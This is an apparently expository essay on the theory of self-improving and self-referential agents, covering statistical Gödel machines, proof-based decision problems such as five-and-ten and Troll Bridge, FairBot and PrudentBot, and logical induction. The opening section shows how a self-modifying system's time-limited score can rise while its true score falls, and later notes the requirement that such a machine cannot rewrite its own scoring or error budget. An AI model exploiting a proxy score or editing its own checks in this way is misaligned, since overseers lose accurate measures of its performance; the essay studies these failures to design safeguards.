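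However, the time-limited score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs that shows this without any self-reference. With six tasks, each program answers some tasks correctly at once, answers others correctly but only after the time limit, and gets the rest wrong:

| Program | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Score with time limit | True score |
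|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. A gate that is perfect for the time-limited score accepts every update, because the slow answers never counted toward that score. An occasional evaluation with a longer limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast such losses can grow when the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

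### Tests with a lifetime error budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. Their machine compares a candidate with the current version on a fixed score and accepts it only if fresh data give strong enough evidence of improvement. If each test had a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, errors would accumulate over a long life. The machine therefore has a total error budget δ, and attempt k may use only

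α(k) = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 0.05, the first three attempts get shares of 0.025, about 0.0083 and about 0.0042. All the shares sum to δ, so the probability that the machine ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

In one version of the test, the machine starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fixed fraction of what it has, say a fifth, on the candidate in each comparison. If the candidate is no better on average, the expected amount never grows, and the probability that the amount ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The machine needs 40 units on the first attempt, which takes 21 straight wins, and 2,200 units on the tenth, which takes 43.

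The guarantee requires the machine to fix the candidate before it draws the test data. The machine also can't rewrite the scoring, the test or the record of the budget, whereas the Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software. The test compares only two versions on one score, while the target theorem compares two whole futures. Under these restrictions, if the machine is scored by the same measure throughout, the probability that its score never falls is at least 1 − δ.

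The lifetime error budget also makes the machine reject many real improvements. In one simulated setting, a candidate is better by an average of 0.10 per comparison, each scored +1 or −1, and the test may use at most 512 comparisons. A test at the 5% level accepts this candidate about 29% of the time, but by the tenth attempt the shrinking budget lowers this to under 5%. Even the best possible test under that budget would accept it only about 15% of the time. Across four simulated settings, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with any mistaken acceptance from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the machine ended with lower scores than one that used a 5% level every time.

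Wu and colleagues also ran a short demonstration with an image classifier. The machine accepted a first update that raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%, then rejected a second that made almost no difference. In their revised paper, they no longer count some earlier results on other tasks as certified improvements, because the bounds shown for them don't justify accepting the updates.

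A machine of this kind can also stop accepting changes to its code. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt uses at most N comparisons of the +1 or −1 type, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most 2^N · δ. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 51. With N = 512, the bound is too large to matter in practice, but it is still finite, so acceptances eventually stop.

Testing raises a further problem if the machine can enlarge the set of predictors it chooses from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that changes itself when it can prove an immediate gain in utility, where utility may depend on how well the agent fits a finite sample. Suppose it classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and keeps raising the degree because the fit improves. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels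 on ten points, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence about the next one. Wang and colleagues prove that the standard learning guarantees still hold after self-modification if and only if the whole family of predictors the agent could reach has bounded capacity, meaning there is a limit to how many points the family can label in every possible way. As a safeguard, they require a change to show a clear improvement on separate data and cap capacity according to the size of the training sample.

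The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems edit their own code, which directs a language model. Unlike the original Gödel machine, they judge edits by benchmark results, without proofs or a comparison with all later rewrites. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that such systems still depend on tests and criteria that people designed.

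### What self-simulation and self-revision add

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system must simulate and modify itself in a particular way to keep improving. Using Kleene's theorem, they show that some program can run its own code for T steps, evaluate the result and output a modified version, which is the structure their central conjecture requires. But evaluation and modification can be any computable procedures, so the new version need not be better.

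They also report that such a program can be equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherit its global optimality. They get this result by redesigning the evaluation and modification steps to match the Gödel machine's, so the optimality doesn't come from self-simulation. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their own discussion, where they concede that an introspective self-improver gives up global optimality and only approaches it as T grows. A simulation of T steps can't show what happens afterwards, whereas the target theorem covers the machine's remaining lifetime.

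Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks whether self-revision can extend what an agent is able to compute. Suppose an agent changes itself by computable steps, with access to some fixed outside resource, and always ends with a yes or a no. An ordinary program with the same resource can simulate the whole process, including every change to the part that makes the changes, so it can answer the same questions. Without outside help, a program therefore cannot rewrite itself into one that solves the halting problem. Lu's theorem does not limit practical improvement, since an agent can keep getting faster, for example by storing more and more answers.

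Lu also examines when an agent that has learned a rule from a teacher can safely stop asking. Suppose the rule takes a number's last three binary digits and adds up some of them, ignoring carries. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and hears 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both "add the last two digits" and "take the third digit from the end", but the two rules give different answers for 1. The answers for 3 and 5 already implied the answer for 6. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, the three answers determine the rule for every number.

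The agent knows when to stop here because it knows the form of the rule. Lu proves that no program can compute a sufficient set of questions for every pair of candidate rules given as code. Let one rule always answer 0 and the other answer 1 to question t if a given program e halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise. If e halts, a sufficient set must include a question on which the rules differ. Running both rules on the finitely many questions in the set would therefore show whether e ever halts.

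## Choosing an action by proving its consequences

The Gödel machine uses proofs to judge changes to its own code. An agent can judge ordinary acts the same way, which might avoid the 0/0 problem. If an agent is certain that it will stay at home, it can't calculate its expected utility given that it goes out, but it can still look for a proof of the sentence "if I go out, my utility is 7".

### Reading the consequences off the code

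Let A be the agent's program, and let U be a program that runs the agent's world and returns the resulting utility. U may run A in several places, and A has the text of both programs. For each act a, the agent searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of a sentence of the form

A() = a → U() = u,

where A() and U() are the outputs of the two programs. It then takes the act with the highest proved utility.

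Suppose U plays two copies of A against each other in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Both copies return A(), so PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and the agent cooperates without being told that the other player is a copy. Soares and Fallenstein use this method to specify updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy before considering any observations. They point out that the agent finds every copy of itself in the world through the proof.

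### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant give these programs for the world and the agent:

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

A():  search for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
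      otherwise return 10
```

The agent takes the five if its search is long enough, although we would expect it to take the ten. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". We can reason about P in PA as follows.

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
2. The world then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
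3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false condition. In logic, a conditional with a false condition counts as true, whatever its conclusion.
4. So P is true.

PA has now proved that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. (Since its search has a limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which exists.)

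Every step of this proof is valid and P is true, but the agent misuses P by treating "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as information about what it would get by taking the ten. The conditional rules out only the case where the agent takes the ten and gets a nonzero payoff, which doesn't arise because the agent takes the five. The agent can also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" by reading the world's code. The two conditionals don't conflict, since both are true of an agent that takes the five, but only the second describes how the world responds to taking the ten. The first is true because the agent takes the five, which is the decision it is supposed to justify.

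Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Further thought doesn't correct the error, because the agent's choice of the five keeps P true. A little uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when reasoning about the case where it does.

### Limits, search orders and the chicken rule

The simplest fix is to limit the proof search. If the limit is low enough, the agent finds no proof of P and takes the ten by default. It is then safe only because it hasn't found the proof and its programmer happened to make the better act the default.

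Another option is for the agent to search through short proofs first and choose based on what they show about both actions. In this simple world, the agent takes the ten, because proving that each bill is worth its face value takes only a few lines. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace the world's program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the legitimate proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about the same length.

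Soares and Fallenstein order the search by outcome instead. Their procedure looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second best, and so on. It carries out the first such policy it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent finds the proof that taking the ten yields ten dollars before it considers any outcome worth less, so a proof that taking the ten yields nothing cannot affect its choice.

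Such an agent could still find a spurious proof that an act is good. But it carries out the act as soon as it finds the proof, so the condition "if I do this" is true. If PA proves only truths, the proved outcome follows. The agent therefore gets the best outcome it can prove for any policy. This guarantee doesn't help when no such proof exists, as in many worlds that involve chance. The procedure also needs a halting oracle because it considers proofs of every length.

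The guarantee also fails if the procedure advises a different program. Suppose High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and the program's only instruction is to return Low. PA proves that this program never returns Medium, so "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3" is vacuously true, and the procedure may recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein question whether such a program has any more options than a rock with the word "Low" written on it.

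The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs more directly. Before comparing acts, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Suppose PA proved that taking the ten yields nothing. PA also proves that taking the ten yields ten dollars, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the spurious proof doesn't exist and the rule never triggers. If the agent can only search for proofs up to a certain length, the limit must be somewhat higher for proofs about its own behaviour than for the proofs it uses to compare acts.

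The chicken rule works by keeping the agent from proving in advance what it will do. To know that the rule never fires, the agent would have to know that its logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove this.

### Troll Bridge

The forum post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, due to Sam Eisenstat, that exploits this gap. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent:

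| Act | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent can easily prove that staying yields 0, so we can simplify its rule for this problem. It crosses if PA proves that crossing yields +10, and stays otherwise. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10", and suppose PA proves X.

1. Suppose the agent crosses. It must have a proof that crossing yields +10.
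2. Crossing cannot yield both +10 and −10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA can also check that the agent has its proof of +10 and that its code then makes it cross. So PA proves that the agent does cross.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves X. The agent is then certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it stays and gets 0. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, a program that always crosses would get +10.

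The same argument applies to an evidential agent that assigns probability 0 to whatever PA refutes, even though crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far more than staying, if the agent gave an explosion a 1% chance. To avoid dividing by zero, this agent needs its own chicken rule, which makes it take any act to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and it stays if there is a tie. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

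Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent's expected utility given crossing is then −10, so it would never cross to maximize utility. If it crosses, the chicken rule must have made it cross, and the bridge explodes. Once again, if the sentence is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would explode, and it would still refuse if an explosion yielded −0.000001 instead of −10.

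Random exploration, which helped some of the self-predicting agents, doesn't solve the problem if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. The post claims, without proving it, that an agent that learns from both experience and proofs may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again. An agent that learns only by trial and error keeps crossing if it is optimistic enough at the start.

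### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

One commenter on the post defends the agent that acts only on proofs. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent and the bridge explodes, so the agent does better to stay. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it crossing would be right to conclude that the bridge will explode.

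The post's author accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot justify crossing, but objects that it behaves as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. The author compares it to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She decides against the move because she thinks only poor players put their queen in danger, and a poor player would fail to carry out the checkmate. In the discussion, the author concedes that an odd-looking move can be real evidence of future mistakes. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad only because of the mistakes it is supposed to predict.

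Refusing to cross is harder to justify for an agent that uses probabilities, since it could cross as a calculated risk. An agent that refuses resembles the evidential agent that gives up smoking. Defenders of the evidential agent appeal to the urge it has already felt, but Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that this defence fails when act and outcome are perfectly correlated. On Troll Bridge the agent has proved the correlation, so introspection cannot remove it.

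Another commenter suggests that the agent stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. The author answers that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its beliefs about anything else had become reliable. It would also need a way to tell harmful thoughts from useful ones in advance. Giving up the chicken rule would remove this version of the problem but bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which the author considers much more common.

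### What would follow from an impossible act

Both problems arise because the agent uses "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" to work out what would happen if it took the ten. A better answer requires a logical counterfactual, an account of what would be true if a program returned something that it provably does not return. Ordinary counterfactuals change a fact and keep the laws, but this change contradicts the laws of logic. Soares and Fallenstein ask which of those laws should be given up and how this would affect other programs.

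If we imagine that A cooperates, we should also imagine that its exact copies cooperate. A program that does what A does 80% of the time should be affected too. But it is unclear what should happen to a program that never mentions A and only uses a rough model of how such agents behave. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory theory of this and thought there might not be one.

One proposal judges a counterfactual by the lengths of proofs. According to the post, this proposal generalizes the chicken rule, and Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to it. The post's author prefers that agents learn counterfactuals from experience. The agent's expectations would have to match the results of the acts it takes, but they could contradict a conditional it has proved about an act it doesn't take. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes disregard a valid proof. For example, after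 many safe crossings, it could go on expecting +10 despite the proof of −10.

From outside the world, it seems we could answer the question by replacing the agent's program with one that takes the ten and seeing what happens. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this assumes a division between the agent and the rest of the world, which has a slot for the agent. An agent inside the world cannot observe that division. Perhaps no counterfactuals are correct and agents just invent them. Still, people reliably take the ten dollars, and researchers can't yet explain how people evaluate taking the five. A person might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five", which is an odd prediction but harmless because it concerns the worse act.

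### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the ten by default and takes the five only if it finds a certain proof, so Löb's theorem leads it to take the five. The theorem helps when the action that requires a proof is the one we want the agent to take.

Suppose two different programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as in the twin version, and each can read the other's code. In the 1980s, researchers found that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against every other program. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both programs defect. Simulating the opponent is no better, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

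*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, although one might expect both proof searches to fail because each seems to depend on the other's result. Let C₁ mean that the first FairBot cooperates and C₂ that the second does.

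1. From the code, PA proves □C₁ → C₂ and □C₂ → C₁.
2. If "C₁ and C₂" is provable, then C₁ and C₂ are each provable, so both programs cooperate.
3. PA therefore proves that if "C₁ and C₂" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "C₁ and C₂".

Each program finds this proof and cooperates. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof, so on a casual reading of the code, mutual defection would also have seemed consistent. The programs don't need to have the same text or programming language, and they can use different formal theories as long as these share a suitable common core.

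If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so Barasz and colleagues call it unexploitable. No opponent can get more than 2 against it, and another FairBot gets 2. So if both players submit FairBot, neither can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

### Telling a fair opponent from a pushover

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give it a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because many things could count as CooperateBots. For example, a cold virus could count as one because it hasn't mutated into something worse, but that doesn't oblige someone with a cold to infect friends in return.

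Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

The second test needs the stronger theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. With PA alone for both tests, PrudentBot could no longer cooperate with itself.

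The payoffs to the program in each row are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against each opponent in the table. Barasz and colleagues prove that the test against a third program is essential for modal agents, whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because PA proves that both opponents cooperate with it.

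But no program does best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Some slower versions of FairBot rely on stronger consistency assumptions, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with the slowest of them. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one might naturally meet, but they have no formal definition of "natural".

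### Cooperation with a limited search

FairBot as defined so far has to know whether a proof of any length exists, which no program can always determine. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits each proof to k characters. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs do when k is very large. Without a hint, all of them answered incorrectly at first, usually because neither program seems able to make the first move.

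Write □ₙS for "S has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch proves that if the theory proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

and the function f grows fast enough, then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Now let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. If k is too small for any useful proof, both defect, but above the threshold both cooperate.

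The result extends to pairs of different programs with different limits. Two such programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each searches through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Critch notes that each program benefits from its own cooperation before it decides to cooperate, because its opponent has already read its code. Causal decision theory leaves out this benefit.

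The theory may also apply to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that some formal designs for institutions cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and others do the reverse. They argue that game theory is still poorly equipped to predict even single games of this kind. Barasz and colleagues are also cautious about applying their theorems to companies and governments, because the theorems assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require enormous computations.

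The prisoner's dilemma is also an easy case, because it has only one obvious outcome for fair players to agree on. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person can't predict the agent but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this, proves that 1 is its best choice, and writes 1.

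## Assigning probabilities to statements about one's own beliefs

An agent that acts only on proofs has no opinion about a sentence until it has proved or refuted it. People often form opinions sooner. A programmer may be 90% sure that a program will finish within an hour before running it. An agent that reads its own code needs similar opinions about what the code will do and what the agent will come to believe.

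### Why probability theory leaves no room for mathematical doubt

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two reasons we may be unsure what a known program will output. We may not know its input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and then only an observation can settle the question. Or we may know the input but not have worked out the result, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and then we can settle the question by thinking longer, without any observation. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and it is the kind an agent has about its own next action when it knows its code and its input.

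Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is 7, even without having computed it. I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

The usual defence of probability theory is that a person who breaks its laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. When the bets are about mathematics, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one fact that the other person doesn't. Someone who offers even odds on a digit of π loses to anyone who has calculated it, so only a logically omniscient person is safe.

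The forum post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* notes that no computable probability distribution obeys the laws of probability for all sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. The proof is a diagonal argument. If a program could calculate such a distribution to any accuracy, another program D could estimate the probabilities of its own two possible outputs and then return the less likely one. D halts, so Peano arithmetic (PA) proves what it outputs, and the distribution should give that output probability 1. This contradicts D's estimate, which was at most one half.

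### Tarski's theorem

An agent that reasons about its beliefs needs sentences about sentences. The simplest would use a predicate for truth, with

True("S") ↔ S

for every sentence S. But the construction behind Löb's theorem also gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true". The predicate would then make L true exactly when it is not true. Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936 states that no consistent theory able to express arithmetic has a predicate for which it proves this equivalence for every sentence of its own language. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one, but then the richer language lacks a definition of its own truth.

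Replacing truth with probability doesn't remove the difficulty if the agent must know its probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". If the agent's probability for G were below one half, the agent would be certain of this, so it would give G a probability of 1. If the probability were one half or more, the agent would be certain of that, so it would give G a probability of 0.

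### Knowing one's probabilities to any precision short of exactness

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a weaker requirement that a system can meet. For every sentence S and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

A system that gives a statement S a probability of 0.3 is certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes this result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

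Under this scheme, G no longer causes a contradiction. If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) is below one half, which is what G means, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.6, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The only remaining value is one half. Every open interval around one half includes values on both sides, so the system never becomes certain which side P(G) is on, and it can give G a probability of one half.

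A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the scheme for all sentences at once, but by the diagonal argument above, no program can calculate these probabilities. Reflective oracles, which developed from this work, have a similar existence proof.

The lack of exact knowledge also leads the system to consider G as likely as not, even though G is false. P(G) equals one half, so it isn't below one half. For every positive whole number n, the system is certain that P(G) is within 1/n of one half, but it gives a probability of one half to the claim that P(G) is lower than one half. These beliefs are compatible only if the system allows for a gap between P(G) and one half that is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

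The same gap also allows the procrastination paradox to arise again. Suppose a sequence of agents share the probability assignment P, and agent n presses a button unless P assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. Let E(n) be the sentence "some agent presses the button at step n or later".

1. If P(E(n + 1)) is below 1, the system is certain of this by the reflection scheme. It is then certain that agent n presses the button, so P(E(n)) = 1.
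2. If P(E(n + 1)) is 1, then P(E(n)) is 1 as well, because E(n + 1) implies E(n).

Every E(n) therefore has probability 1, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button. The thread *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* mentions a proof that Christiano's logic fails in this situation. So the scheme lets a system describe its beliefs almost perfectly, but doesn't make those beliefs a safe basis for trusting a successor.

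*How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Kripke left some self-referential sentences without a truth value, and the probabilistic version can likewise leave undecided whether a sentence's probability is above 0, or whether it is below 1.

### Beliefs as share prices

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the requirement that a reasoner obey the laws of probability at every moment. Their reasoner is a program that revises its probabilities each day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that PA proves in at most n characters. The aim is for the program to assign good probabilities to sentences long before the prover reaches them.

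The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices. A share in a statement S pays $1 if S is true and nothing if S is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell any number of shares at these prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that agrees with the theorems found so far and respects "and", "or" and "not". A share in S and a share in "not S" are together worth $1 in every such world. If a share paid its owner only when the prover reached S, its price would measure the chance that S is provable, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. Shares in S and "not S" would then both be worth nothing if neither sentence were provable, although one of the two must be true.

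Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the prover later proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world. The trader has gained at least $5, even if the prover never settles A or B separately.

A trader here is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, and its running time on day n may grow only polynomially in n, for instance in proportion to n² or n³. A trader exploits the market if its total worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

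For example, a market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would not qualify. A trader could buy one share a day and risk only what it spent before the prover reached the sentence. After that, the trader would gain 50 cents a day.

Each program in Solomonoff's mixture predicts the whole sequence, whereas a trader can correct a single mistake without predicting anything else. For example, if S and "not not S" have different prices, the trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without knowing what S is about.

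Each strategy must also be a continuous function of the prices. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". A share in it pays $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to change its order gradually, for example from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one at 51 cents, so at some price in between it does neither.

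### Building a market that no efficient trader can beat

Suppose first that the market faces a single trader whose strategy for the day it can read. The market adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then raises any result below $0 to $0 and lowers any above $1 to $1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices is unchanged by this adjustment. For example, if a trader buys 3 − 4x shares at price x, the only unchanged price is $0.75, where it buys nothing. In general, at unchanged prices the trader can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

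A program can search through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these. On day n, prices are close enough if the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The limits through any given day add up to less than $1.

To defend against every efficient trader, the market combines them into one:

1. A program lists all efficient traders. It does this by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off any run that exceeds its limit.
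2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a version with a budget of b dollars. This version scales down its trades so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world.
3. A trading firm adds up these versions, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). On day n, it includes only the first n traders.
4. The market sets its prices against the firm.

The firm can lose at most the sum of all the budgets times their weights, which is $2. The third trader with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/256, so if it gained $768, it would add $3 to the firm's gains. Even if the firm lost $2 on all the others, it would be ahead by $1, which the prices prevent. The third trader therefore can't gain $768, and the same argument gives every other trader its own limit.

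### What the market learns about mathematics

Many results follow from the fact that no trader can exploit the market. For example, every price converges. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0.

More usefully, market prices can reflect a pattern before the prover confirms its instances. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA has no general proof of this. For each n, let S(n) be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". PA can prove S(n) by running the program, but this might take until day 2^n. S(n) is quick to write down, so a trader could keep buying shares in these sentences if they stayed cheap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of S(n) on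 day n tends to $1. Likewise, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents.

Logical inductors can also learn from observation. If some sentences describe a sequence of bits about which the theory has no axioms, the probabilities the inductor assigns in the limit dominate Solomonoff's M on that sequence, but M does not dominate them.

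The market also prices statements about the consistency of its own axioms. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. The price of "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can both have consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every true statement about all numbers as it checks more cases.

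### Prices for sentences about prices

Sentences about the market's own prices are sentences about a computation, which the prover can eventually check by rerunning the market's program. Traders also take today's prices as input when they trade. If the market underprices a true sentence about those prices, a trader can buy it and wait for the prover to confirm it.

Suppose a program can efficiently write down a sequence of sentences S(n), and let R(n) be the sentence "on day n, the price of S(n) is between 60 and 70 cents". If the price of S(n) on day n is inside this range by more than a small margin, the price of R(n) that day is close to $1. If the price of S(n) is outside the range by more than the margin, the price of R(n) is close to $0. The margin and the error in the price of R(n) both shrink to zero over time. As in Christiano's scheme, there is no guarantee exactly at the endpoints,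 but unlike in that scheme, a program can calculate the beliefs.

Let X(n) be the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". The price of X(n) on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. If it stayed noticeably lower, the sentences would be true and traders would buy them. If it stayed noticeably higher, they would be false and traders would sell.

Each day, X(n) is either true or false, depending on which side of 80 cents the price falls. Someone who later recalculates the price precisely can tell whether X(n) is true, but the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences among X(1), …, X(n) comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again as n grows, so the price is a reasonable probability.

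### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor also learns not to expect its beliefs to rise or fall on average. Its price for S(n) on day n approaches its estimate that day of the price on a chosen later day. If it expected the price to rise from 20 to 60 cents on average, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

A stronger theorem covers the case where the reasoner learns what it will believe. Roughly,

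P_now(S | P_later(S) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose the inductor now gives S a probability of 20%. Its conditional probability for S, given that it will later assign S more than 95%, is about 95% or more.

An agent that relies on proof can't have this kind of trust in general, because by Löb's theorem it can't prove that whatever it will later prove is true. The inductor doesn't need such a proof, because traders push its current prices into line with its later ones. The theorem has to allow for exceptions such as the sentence S, "tomorrow's price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". If tomorrow's price is 50 cents or more, S is false, so the inductor should disagree with that price. The theorem avoids this case with a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price rises above p, instead of switching on at p.

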